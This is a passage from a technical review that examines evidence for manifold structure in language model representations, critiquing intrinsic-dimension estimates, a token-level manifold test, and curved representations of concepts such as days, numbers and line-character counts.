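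Mabrok also tried to measure curvature by applying local PCA around each hidden state and calculating the share of the neighbours' variance outside the main directions. The share was on the order of 10^−5 at every layer, which he takes as evidence of a smooth and nearly flat surface. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the neighbourhoods. By the volume law, the nearest 20 of 1,800 points on a 20-dimensional surface fill a ball with about 80% of the radius of the whole cloud. If the surface were a sphere, its radius would have to be roughly 160 times that of the neighbourhood to leave such a small share outside the tangent space. The whole layer would then be almost flat, and ordinary PCA should find only about 20 substantial directions in it.

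PCA can leave a residual this small on any cloud of points, curved or not, if it keeps nearly as many components as there are neighbours, because k neighbours span at most k − 1 directions after centring. Mabrok also estimated how fast the tangent planes rotate between neighbouring points and reports that the rate stays bounded. But any finite set of measurements is bounded, so this does not support smoothness either.

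*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) tracks the final-layer states of Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they write out their reasoning on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. Based on more than 25,000 of these trajectories, it reports maximum-likelihood estimates of intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 in every domain and at both model sizes. PCA needed far more directions to capture 95% of the variance, with 501 for law in the smaller model and 274 in the larger, about 235 for science in both, and 501 for mathematics in both. The repeated 501 may be a ceiling set by the number of samples or by the software, in which case the true counts are higher.

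A flat cloud can have a local dimension estimate of 20 and a linear count in the hundreds, so this gap alone does not show that a surface is strongly curved. For example, in a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose i-th variance is proportional to i^(−1.3), PCA needs about 750 directions to capture 95% of the variance, while the participation ratio is about 10. Anderson nevertheless treats the ratio of the linear count to the local estimate as a measure of how tangled the surface is. He reports that the ratio for law falls from about 10 to about 1 in the larger model, which he calls complete untangling, but his own figures give a ratio between 11 and 14 (274 divided by 20 to 25).

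Avitan and colleagues found the widest gap between datasets when they checked the manifold premise behind MANCE, their concept-erasure method. At layers 4, 8 and 12, TwoNN dimension estimates ranged from 34 to 53 on prompts that test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). On short biographies labelled by gender, they ranged from 365 to 461. In their discussion, they cite only the sycophancy range as support for the premise. The gender estimates are about ten times higher, and they affect the method in practice because MANCE uses TwoNN to decide how many local directions to keep.

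Avitan and colleagues also compared the direction that best separates the two classes over the whole dataset with the corresponding direction around each point. The average angle was 77° to 83° for sycophancy and 52° to 56° for gender. A curved surface would produce large angles, but so would noisy local estimates, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. They accept that the angles do not directly measure curvature.

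| Study | Model and width D | Data point | Sample | Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, three sizes; 480–2,560 | Protein, averaged over positions | 25,299 | TwoNN | Peaks 20, 25, 32; plateau 5–7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT, three sizes; 512 in the smallest | Image, averaged over positions | 90,000 | TwoNN | Peaks 25, 28, 32; minimum 22 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models; 4,096 | Last token of a 20-word passage | 10,000 per set | GRIDE | Order of 10 |
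| Mabrok | GPT-2, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M; 768 | Every token | About 1,800 | TwoNN; maximum likelihood | Peaks 19.2–21.7; 23.1–27.0 |
| Mabrok | GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1B; 1,600–2,048 | Every token | About 1,800 | TwoNN; maximum likelihood | Peaks 20.2–22.1; 27.0–29.8 |
| Anderson | Llama 3 8B and 3.1 70B, final layer | Tokens of written reasoning | Over 25,000 trajectories | Maximum likelihood | 20–25 |
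| Avitan and colleagues | Language model, layers 4, 8, 12 | Sycophancy prompt | – | TwoNN | 34–53 |
| Avitan and colleagues | Language model, layers 4, 8, 12 | Biography | – | TwoNN | 365–461 |

Other work looks for differences between individual inputs. Fan Yin and colleagues (2024) used the local dimension around an input to judge whether the model's answer was truthful. Ferrara and colleagues (2025) found that in GPT-2, the dimension of a cloud of tokens correlates with how badly the model predicts the next token. Mabrok explains this with a theory in which positions of higher local dimension are harder to predict. This is compatible with the tendency of better models to have higher peaks in dimension, because the correlation is across inputs to the same model rather than across models.

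### Changes during training

Before training, the dimension was flat across layers in the protein and image models. Valeriani and colleagues followed the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 through 500,000 training steps. The early peak appeared within the first 10,000 steps. Most of the compression in the middle layers came between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, while the dimension in the last layers rose towards that of the input. The largest iGPT model also developed its early peak first, and its minimum and second peak later.

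Using the released intermediate versions of Pythia, Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension estimates grew at every layer during training and became more sharply peaked. Training therefore does not always change dimension in the same direction. It lowered the estimates in the middle layers of a protein model but raised them in the middle layers of a language model, though the protein vectors were averages over positions and the language vectors came from the last token.

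Larger models had higher peaks in all three families, but the peaks did not grow in proportion to width. Between Pythia's 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions, the width rose from 2,560 to 4,096 and the peak rose steeply. Between the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions, the width rose to 5,120 and the peak changed much less.

### Image and text encoders

An encoder usually outputs one vector per input, so it is clearer what counts as a data point. The training objective often directly shapes the geometry of these vectors, so results from language models may not hold for encoders.

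CLIP is trained on photographs and captions to place the vectors of matching pairs close together and those of mismatched pairs far apart. Avitan and colleagues ran TwoNN on its 768-coordinate image vectors to choose the number of local directions for MANCE, using training sets of 1,200 celebrity face photographs each. They report only that the estimates across their image and text datasets were typically well above 8. Even a precise value for the image vectors would apply only to photographs of faces, which vary in fewer ways than photographs in general.

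In the broadest comparison of vision encoders trained without labels, by Mordacq and colleagues, accuracy tended to rise with linear spread and to fall as the spanning-tree estimate of dimension rose. A good encoder may therefore spread its vectors over many directions overall while keeping them locally low-dimensional.

Some objectives explicitly encourage a wide spread. VICReg penalises coordinates that vary too little and pairs of coordinates that correlate, to keep the vectors from collapsing into a few directions. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, goes further and trains the vectors to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. It projects each batch onto random lines and penalises any departure of the projected values from a bell curve.

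If LeJEPA's objective succeeds, every direction carries the same variance, so the linear claim fails completely. The local-dimension claim could still hold, because even a one-dimensional curve can come close to passing LeJEPA's test. The closed curve from the first section has equal variance in 4,096 directions, and its projection onto a random line is a sum of thousands of small waves. For random points on the curve, the distribution of that sum is very close to a bell curve. By the theorem in the previous section, an encoder built from Lipschitz operations cannot raise the dimension of its input. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface, the encoder can only spread its outputs through the whole space by folding that surface tightly. Tight folding gives the surface a small reach, so each tangent space is accurate over a shorter distance. Such an encoder could be a poor choice for methods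 that rely on tangent spaces, even if the local dimension of its outputs is low.

Text encoders have received less attention in this line of work. In 2023 Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues passed texts through RoBERTa, a masked language model, and treated the token vectors from each text as a separate cloud of points. The average dimension was about 9 for human writing in several alphabetic languages and about 1.5 lower for machine-generated text. Each cloud contains only the variation within a single text, so its dimension cannot be compared directly with that of a cloud in which every point is a different text.

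### Why the numbers differ

Pooling by averaging over positions lowers the estimated dimension. Valeriani and colleagues found this on small photographs, though the profile across layers kept its shape. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each position and leaves what the positions share, which may help explain why the protein plateau is so low.

When every token is a data point, tokens from the same passage form clumps, so a point's nearest neighbours may come from its own passage. The dimension estimate then partly describes how the hidden state moves along one text. This applies to Mabrok's 1,800 vectors, which came from a limited number of passages, and to Anderson's, which came from consecutive reasoning steps.

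Dimension estimates also depend on the choice of texts. In all five models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the estimates were lower for novels than for Wikipedia or the mixed web corpus. Sycophancy prompts follow a few templates, whereas the biographies come from many different web pages, so the biographies should have a higher dimension, but it is doubtful that variety alone can explain a tenfold difference.

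TwoNN uses only the shortest distances, while Cheng and colleagues looked for a range over which the estimate is stable. Doubling or halving their neighbour rank hardly changed the results. This stability helps rule out noise as the main source of the estimates, but it is weak evidence for a surface. For 10,000 points from an isotropic Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, which has no surface, doubling the rank around 32 changes the estimate by only about 7%.

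Many transformers have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, which affect some dimension estimators much more than others. Suppose a cloud of points has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. Raising one coordinate's standard deviation to 100 reduces the participation ratio from 4,096 to about 2. With 10,000 points, the TwoNN estimate falls only from about 400 to about 340, because a point's nearest neighbours have nearly the same value on the large coordinate. Rescaling the coordinates before measuring can therefore greatly change a linear estimate and leave a neighbour-based one almost unchanged.

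### Tens, hundreds and thousands

The figure of 400 in the last example shows how far the estimates can fall short. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, the squared distances from a typical point to the others have a mean of about 2D and a standard deviation of about √(6D). With N points, the nearest neighbour lies some z standard deviations below the mean, where z is about 3.3 for 1,800 points and 3.7 for 10,000. The slope that TwoNN measures there is roughly

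1.6 · z · √D,

so when D is large the estimate grows like the square root of the dimension. With Mabrok's 1,800 points, a cloud with no structure at all would give about 150 in 768 dimensions and about 250 in 2,048.

Such a cloud could therefore never have produced an estimate in the thousands, so contrasting tens with thousands exaggerates the evidence. Comparing tens with hundreds is more useful, and there the agreement is informative. Mabrok's estimates of about 20 are far below 150, so the hidden states are not spread equally over all their coordinates, and small samples cannot explain the difference. The bias is also fairly small when a cloud really has a few dozen equally important directions. A more exact version of the calculation gives an estimate of about 24 for 1,800 points in 30 dimensions. The bias grows with dimension, and 10,000 points in 100 dimensions give about 55.

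The gender estimates of 365 to 461 are about what TwoNN would give for 10,000 points from an isotropic cloud with several thousand dimensions. At that level, TwoNN can hardly distinguish low-dimensional structure from no such structure. The biographies are a clear exception to the claim that hidden states have a few dozen dimensions, but these estimates do not show that they lie on a 400-dimensional manifold.

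Even where the estimates agree, they don't show whether the states lie on a curved surface or form a cloud with very unequal variances. To help distinguish the two, one can run the same estimator on an equal number of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. Suppose the estimate for the hidden states is 20. If the Gaussian points also gave 20, the covariance alone would account for the result. If they gave 60, the hidden states would have structure that the covariance does not capture, but that structure could be clusters or sparse features rather than a manifold.

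## Statistical tests for manifold structure

Most of the dimension estimates so far are averages over a whole point cloud, so they cannot show whether the cloud lies on one manifold. For example, a thread glued to a sheet of paper is not a single manifold, but it still has an average dimension between 1 and 2. A test has to examine points one at a time. Fefferman and colleagues devised a test for manifolds of bounded volume and reach, but Robinson and colleagues consider it unusable in practice because it does not specify the values of key constants. Plotting methods such as UMAP cannot test for a manifold because they fit one to any data. Robinson and colleagues therefore built their own test and ran it on the token embeddings of four open language models.

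### Counting neighbours

The test treats each token in the vocabulary separately:

1. Measure the distance from the token's vector to every other token's vector.
2. Count the tokens within radius r for a range of radii, and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r.
3. Look for corners in the plot where the slope changes, at smaller and at larger radii.
4. If a change is significant at the 10⁻³ level, reject the hypothesis that the token's neighbourhood is a manifold. If the slope increases significantly, also reject a weaker hypothesis, the fibre bundle.

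By the volume law, the slope of the plot is the local dimension, so on a manifold the plot should be one straight line, at least up to the reach. Beyond the reach, the slope can increase even on a manifold, as it does on the rolled-up sheet, so the test has to assume a value for the reach and ignore any corners beyond it.

A fibre bundle, in the sense used here, is roughly a thickened manifold. In a long ribbon, for example, each point along the length (the base) carries a copy of the same short segment across the width (the fibre). A small ball on the ribbon grows in two dimensions, but once it is wider than the ribbon it can grow only lengthwise, so the slope of log count against log radius falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues suggest reading the base as signal and the fibre as noise. They prove that for a bundle T over a base S, the number of points within radius r grows like r^(dim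 T) up to some radius ρ that depends on the token, and that beyond ρ the additional count grows like (r − ρ)^(dim S). The slope cannot rise, because the base never has more dimensions than the bundle.

If the ribbon tapers into a thread, the fibre changes from a segment to a single point, so the whole is no longer a bundle. For a ball centred on the thread, the slope starts at 1 and rises when the ball grows large enough to reach the ribbon. A rising slope therefore counts against the bundle model.

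Robinson and colleagues illustrate the test with three symbols in GPT-2. The plot for the hash sign is straight, with a slope of about 53. The plot for the cent sign has a corner at a radius of about 3.9, which is evidence against a manifold but not against a bundle. The plot for the dollar sign has corners at 3.8 and 4.0, and the slope increases at the second. None of the three symbols is significant at the 10⁻³ level, so they do not appear among the results. The corners are close together because distances between tokens vary so little. At a slope of 53, increasing the radius by 5% includes 13 times as many tokens.

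### Results for four vocabularies

In each model, the test rejected the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand. The dimensions below are medians over all tokens, with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Bundle rejections (smaller, larger radius) | Dimension at smaller radius | Dimension at larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 12, 7 | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) |
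| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 0, 1 | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 1, 2 | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0, 0 | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) |

A single genuine exception is enough to refute the manifold hypothesis, even though there are so few rejections. Robinson and colleagues also rely on the spread of the dimensions. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have a larger-radius dimension of 8 or less and another quarter have 32 or more. Their histogram for GPT-2 has at least three peaks. They conclude that none of the four token sets is globally a manifold, and that none can be locally a manifold with a large reach.

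Llemma-7B's estimated small-radius dimension is 4,096, the same as the ambient dimension, so the number of neighbours rises as steeply with radius as the space allows. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, plot one example, a closing brace, whose curve is nearly vertical at a radius of about 1.2. They describe the neighbourhood as a low-dimensional piece thickened by a high-dimensional sphere, and attribute the sphere mostly to noise and model uncertainty. Noise would produce such a curve because it inflates the slope at the shortest distances, so the dimensions estimated at larger radii are probably more meaningful.

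### Rejections that chance would produce

At a threshold of 10⁻³, a well-calibrated test applied once to every token would reject about 50 tokens each in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and 32 each in Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, even if every neighbourhood were a perfect manifold. The actual counts are 68, 54, 33 and 40, respectively. Testing two corners per token would raise the counts expected by chance.

The comparison with chance does not apply if all the p-values in Robinson and colleagues' lists of rejected tokens are already corrected for multiple testing. The paper describes the smallest p-value for each test as accounting for multiple testing, but the lists look uncorrected. Uncorrected p-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so by chance about 25 of GPT-2's would fall between 0.0005 and 0.001, and 24 do. Mistral-7B has 16 in that range, exactly as expected, and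 Pythia-6.9B has 21 where chance would give 25. Only Llemma-7B is far off, with 5 instead of 16.

Across the four models, 18 p-values lie below 10⁻⁵, where chance would produce only one or two. The strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, leaves seven tokens significant at an overall error rate of 5% per model: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma-7B, "CV" in Mistral-7B and "psychotic" in Pythia-6.9B. One such token is enough to reject a manifold with the assumed reach, so the test still rejects it in all four models, provided that the p-values are accurate this far into the tail. They may not be, because the count at each radius includes everything counted at smaller radii, so the points on a curve are not independent.

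The evidence against the fibre bundle is much weaker. After the same correction, only the rejection for "Xan" in GPT-2 remains, because the smallest bundle p-values are 3 × 10⁻⁴ in Llemma-7B and 8 × 10⁻⁵ in Mistral-7B. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), which builds a formal theory of meaning partly on these findings, cites p-values below 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the manifold rejections in all four models and the bundle rejections in three, but only GPT-2 has a bundle p-value that small.

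False positives may also weaken the explanations that Robinson and colleagues give for individual tokens. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet none of the identifiable tokens in the two published lists appears on both. Robinson and colleagues attribute this difference to training, which may be right, but two lists of false positives would also hardly ever overlap.

They also suggest, following a 2020 study of word embeddings by Alexander Jakubowski and colleagues, that words with several meanings produce singularities. As examples, they give "affect", "monitor" and "wins", which are among the tokens where the test rejected the bundle. The same list includes "Malaysian", "donor" and "laughable". Many common words have more than one meaning, so the examples need to be compared with tokens where the test did not reject the bundle.

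### What a genuine rejection would mean

A real corner in the plot can come from a smooth but tightly bent surface rather than a singularity, if the true reach is smaller than Robinson and colleagues assumed. They chose the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that reach is difficult to estimate from samples. They call a rejected token an irregularity, which covers both high curvature and singularities. The distinction matters less for methods that use tangent spaces, because near a sharp bend the tangent space exists but is accurate only over a very short distance, and a fixed vocabulary may have no other tokens within that distance.

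Uneven density is a third possible cause of rejection. The proof behind the test assumes that tokens are sampled from the manifold in proportion to volume, but real vocabularies contain tight clusters, such as numbers, surnames or fragments of one foreign language. Suppose that tokens are thinly scattered on a flat sheet, except for a cluster of 1,000 with a radius of 1. If a token 10 units from the cluster's centre has 10 others within a distance of 9, widening the ball around it from radius 9 to 11 takes in the whole cluster. The slope over that range is about 23, although the sheet has dimension 2. A flat sheet without edges has infinite reach, so no choice of reach prevents this rejection.

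Density also weakens the argument from varying dimension, because a token outside a cluster and a token inside it can have very different slopes on the same surface. A slope fitted over 100 neighbours has a random error of only about 10%, far too little to turn an estimate of 8 into 32. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether one manifold with realistic clusters could have produced the quartiles of their estimates, but a simulation could.

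A p-value measures how surprising a corner would be if the tokens were a random sample from some underlying distribution. But GPT-2's vocabulary is a fixed set of 50,257 tokens, so nobody can collect more tokens near "Xan" to see whether its corner persists. The test also doesn't show that the 99.9% of tokens that passed have manifold neighbourhoods, because, as Robinson and colleagues stress, failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative.

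### Do singularities reach the output?

A token has the same input embedding wherever it occurs, while a hidden state in a later layer depends on the surrounding text. Robinson and colleagues argue that if the token embeddings do not form a manifold, adding context does not fix this. For example, if the token set T consists of two crossing lines, pairs of tokens form a set of crossing planes, which is singular wherever either token is at the crossing. They generalise this using a lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then so is Y. Therefore, if T is not a manifold, the sequences of length w − 1 and those of length w cannot both form manifolds.

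The lemma holds for smooth surfaces in Euclidean space, which is the relevant case here, but not for arbitrary spaces. In 1959 R. H. Bing showed that the product of a line and a space that is not a manifold can be ordinary four-dimensional space.

Their theorem on persistence concerns the output. Let a manifold Z of dimension d contain all the tokens, let each token vector have ℓ coordinates, and let the model read w tokens. Collect m tokens of output. If

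m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then for a generic model the map from input sequences to outputs is an embedding, which means that it keeps distinct inputs distinct and preserves the shape of the set, singularities included.

The factor of 2 comes from the need to avoid self-crossings. A curve in a plane can cross itself in a way that no small shift removes, but in three dimensions almost any small shift separates the strands. In general, removing a set's self-crossings this way requires a space with more than twice the set's dimension. Here the input has wd dimensions and the output supplies mℓ coordinates, so the requirement is mℓ > 2wd.

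Robinson and colleagues use the median smaller-radius dimension for d and find that Mistral-7B meets the conditions with 97 output tokens and Pythia-6.9B with 217. GPT-2 would need 1,038 and Llemma-7B 8,193, more than their context windows hold. With the larger-radius medians, all four models meet the conditions with 11 to 38 tokens. But the median is the wrong quantity to use, because a manifold that contains every token must have at least the dimension of the highest-dimensional neighbourhood, and in GPT-2 even the third quartile is 531.

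The more serious gap is that the underlying theorem applies only to "generic" smooth functions, meaning all except a topologically negligible set. Robinson, Dey and Kushner prove it for one varying token after a fixed prefix. Transformers of a given size form a finite-dimensional family within the space of all smooth functions, so the negligible set could still contain every one of them. Training also favors discarding distinctions that do not help prediction, such as the one between two spellings of a word.

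Even if singularities persist, outputs may still be stable, because a continuous function can map one singular set to another without magnifying small changes. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens get more variable responses, but they leave the experiment to future work.

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tested whether the geometry of the token set is visible in a model's outputs. They prompted Llemma-7B with each of its 32,016 tokens, clearing the context every time, and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 output positions. This gave every token 90 new coordinates, none taken from its embedding. The local dimensions estimated from these coordinates resembled those estimated at larger radii in the original embeddings, but they were more scattered and pulled towards the median of about 10. The high-dimensional structure at smaller radii was barely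 visible in the outputs.

Agreement on a dimension around 10 is weak evidence, because many sets of language vectors give similar estimates. Tokens with almost no neighbours in the embedding table provide stronger evidence. Their estimated dimension in the table is below 1, and the estimates from outputs were also clearly lower for these tokens. Differences in local geometry therefore affect what the model produces. But Robinson, Dey and Kushner checked only dimension, so their study does not show that individual singularities survive.

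### From tokens to contextual states

Mabrok replies that the transformer's processing gives hidden states from the first layer onward a manifold structure that the embedding table lacks. He notes that his maximum-likelihood dimension estimates were inflated before the first layer and closely tracked the TwoNN estimates after it.

Mabrok is right that a result about the table does not automatically carry over. A smooth map can remove a singularity, for example by projecting two crossing lines onto one of them, or create one, for example by bending a circle into a figure of eight. But his evidence doesn't establish the positive claim. Two averages can agree closely even when a cloud's dimension varies from point to point, and the token test is meant to detect that variation. Mabrok suggests comparing dimension at several scales to detect a failure of the manifold model, but he doesn't make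 that comparison in his experiments. He lists ambiguous words and abrupt switches between attention heads as likely places for such a failure.

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse et al., 2025) applied the count-against-radius method to computed states in a much smaller network, an agent with two transformer blocks trained to collect two coins in a room while avoiding moving spotlights. The paper examined vectors in the first transformer block from 250 recorded games, about 4,500 images. Local dimensions fell into four clusters, at 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21. Low values occurred in simple scenes, and high values in scenes with many spotlights or at moments when the agent seemed to be choosing between a coin and safety. Within individual games, the dimension tended to spike around the time the agent collected a coin.

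Curry and colleagues estimated each dimension from the curve between 50 and 90 neighbours, which implies a random error of about 16%. That error makes the boundaries between adjacent clusters uncertain but cannot explain a range from 6 to 21. When they fixed the radius instead of the number of neighbours, the range extended to 45. In four of the eight curves they plotted, the slope fell and then rose, which they interpreted as low-dimensional flares attached to a higher-dimensional bulk. They did not calculate p-values for the rises, and consecutive images from one game are near-duplicates, so uneven density is again a plausible cause.

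They also prove that a stratified space exists for practically any growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes. They present this as strengthening the method, but it also means that such curves can never count against the stratified model. The manifold model is easier to refute because it predicts a constant slope. Supporting the stratified model would require identifying the pieces, showing where they meet, and checking both on new data.

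Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, look for such pieces in the contextual states of language models. They took 500 texts from each of six collections of reviews, tweets and news, and extracted final-layer states from RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained a mixture of seven sparse dictionaries to reconstruct the states. Each dictionary had 32 directions and used a fixed number of them per state, from 8 in the sparsest dictionary to all 32 in the densest. A learned gate set the weight of each dictionary. Texts from similar sources tended to fall in the same group, or stratum. Capturing 75% of a stratum's variance took 5 to 15 PCA directions in RoBERTa, 2 to 16 in Llama and 3 to 12 in the DeepSeek model.

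Li and Sarwate conclude that the states form a stratified space rather than one smooth manifold. Their design could hardly have led to another conclusion, because they fixed the number of strata at five in advance and didn't compare the result with any alternative. Splitting a single curved surface into five regions would also give regions with different PCA counts.

The study's second measure, the average number of dictionary directions in use, does not support the first. In RoBERTa it is between 19.5 and 20.7 in every stratum, close to the 20 that a gate weighting all seven dictionaries equally would give. In Llama, the stratum with a PCA count of 2 uses about 18 directions, nearly as many as the strata with a count of 16. The study does show that states from different kinds of text occupy different regions with different linear spread. This is compatible with a union of manifolds, a single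 uneven manifold, or a sum of sparse features.

Robinson and colleagues note that their token test works on any point cloud. It would suit contextual states better than tokens, because a model can generate as many new hidden states as needed. One sample could be used to choose the reach and flag suspicious points, and a second, independent sample to check whether the same corners reappear around them. Running the same procedure on a smooth synthetic cloud with similar clusters would show how many corners come from uneven density alone.

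## Curved structures found for single concepts

The clearest curves in language models come from experiments in which researchers vary one word in an otherwise fixed sentence, rather than sampling ordinary text, and look at the shape the hidden states trace.

### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for structures without choosing a concept in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. They grouped directions that point in similar ways and examined the states rebuilt from each of 1,000 groups. In three groups from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

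To find out whether models use the circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 of these correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The intervention acted on the token that names the starting day:

1. Reduce the hidden states at that token to their first five PCA components.
2. Fit a linear map from those five numbers to a unit circle on which the seven days are equally spaced.
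3. Move the state to another day's place on the circle, and set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. Two coordinates therefore carry nearly all the information the model needs about the starting day. But a model that has a circle cannot always use it to solve these problems. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 day problems and 10 of the 144 month problems.

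Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving a state from August to June would change the number the model adds, whatever kind of arithmetic follows.

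Engels and colleagues noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. When they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, the states shifted towards the previous or the next day, which they took as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. Clock time moved the states by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock time did. Pushing a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally long push along the direction that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.

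Gupta and colleagues also moved states around the ring at a steady speed. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly. The smooth results in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also came from a late layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural states, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Even with these caveats, their findings make the days of the week a poor example of a continuous concept manifold.

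### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums a + b of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J's early hidden states, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that grows roughly in proportion to the number. They therefore modelled the state for a number a as

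h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where linear regression finds the matrix C at each layer. The straight term and one circle would make an ordinary corkscrew. This generalised helix has four circles that share one axis.

For the causal check, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the state for a′ with the fitted point for a. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. At the best layer, the rise was 8.34 with the real hidden state, 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with the first nine PCA components and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. The helix did worse than PCA on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the states contain structure that the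 helix does not capture.

The data include only whole numbers, and the fitted curve swings widely between them. From 7 to 8, the period-2 part flips sign and the period-5 part turns by 72°. If the four circles had equal radii and the straight term were left out, 7 would be 2.4 radii from 8 but only 0.6 from 17. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with longer periods are larger, which reduces the difference between these distances. A nearest-neighbour method could still pick 17 and 27 as neighbours of 7 and estimate the local direction as "add ten".

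### Character counts on a rippling curve

Much of the text used to train language models has lines of fixed width. Predicting a line break in such text requires a count of the characters already on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer-2 hidden states at each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

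Deleting this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much more where the next token was a line break than elsewhere. In a second experiment, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average state for 42, and added the average state for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the edit to the six dimensions.

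A straight direction tracks the count well, with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would still use a curve. First, keeping 150 values distinguishable along a line requires a huge range of vector lengths, and the network's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. Second, the model has to detect when the count approaches the line width. If each quantity were a single number, an attention head (the component that compares positions) could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing without marking any threshold. With both quantities on curves, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

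They found attention heads that do this. In the hidden state, the cosine similarity between the directions for counts and those for widths is at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, it is close to 1 for counts just below the width. Of the results on single concepts, this is the best evidence that a model uses the curved arrangement itself and not just the subspace containing it.

Fitting hidden states to a neater curve does not necessarily improve a model's performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a model on line breaking. The average error was 4.6 characters after ordinary training on the task and 7.3 after training the states towards an idealised helix.

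### Nine concepts in one layer

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes more widely, in the last-token states of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For most concepts they filled in a template, such as "They are {age} years old", and for the rest they used existing texts. They describe the days as a circle, the years as a helix, and colours as a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. They describe temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, political bias as one-dimensional, and geographical coordinates as a hierarchical tree. A tree is not a manifold at its branching points. In a footnote, they say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, and they leave open whether real hidden states meet the strict definition.

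To test whether the shapes affect behaviour, they sorted the states for a concept into 5 to 10 bins and moved a state from one bin's average towards the next. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. Because the path consisted of straight segments between averages, the result shows that these directions affect the output but doesn't establish that the curve itself does.

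### Why similar values trace a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derive the geometry from two assumptions. Each value of a concept corresponds to a representation, and for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations falls as the values move apart. To see what follows, scale each representation φ to unit length and write the cosine similarity of two values at distance s as g(s²), with g(0) = 1. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for small s

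‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = 2 − 2g(s²) ≈ −2g′(0) · s².

A small step in the concept therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long on the representation manifold. Adding up these steps gives the paper's theorem that shortest paths between concept values correspond to shortest paths on the manifold, with lengths that differ only by that constant factor.

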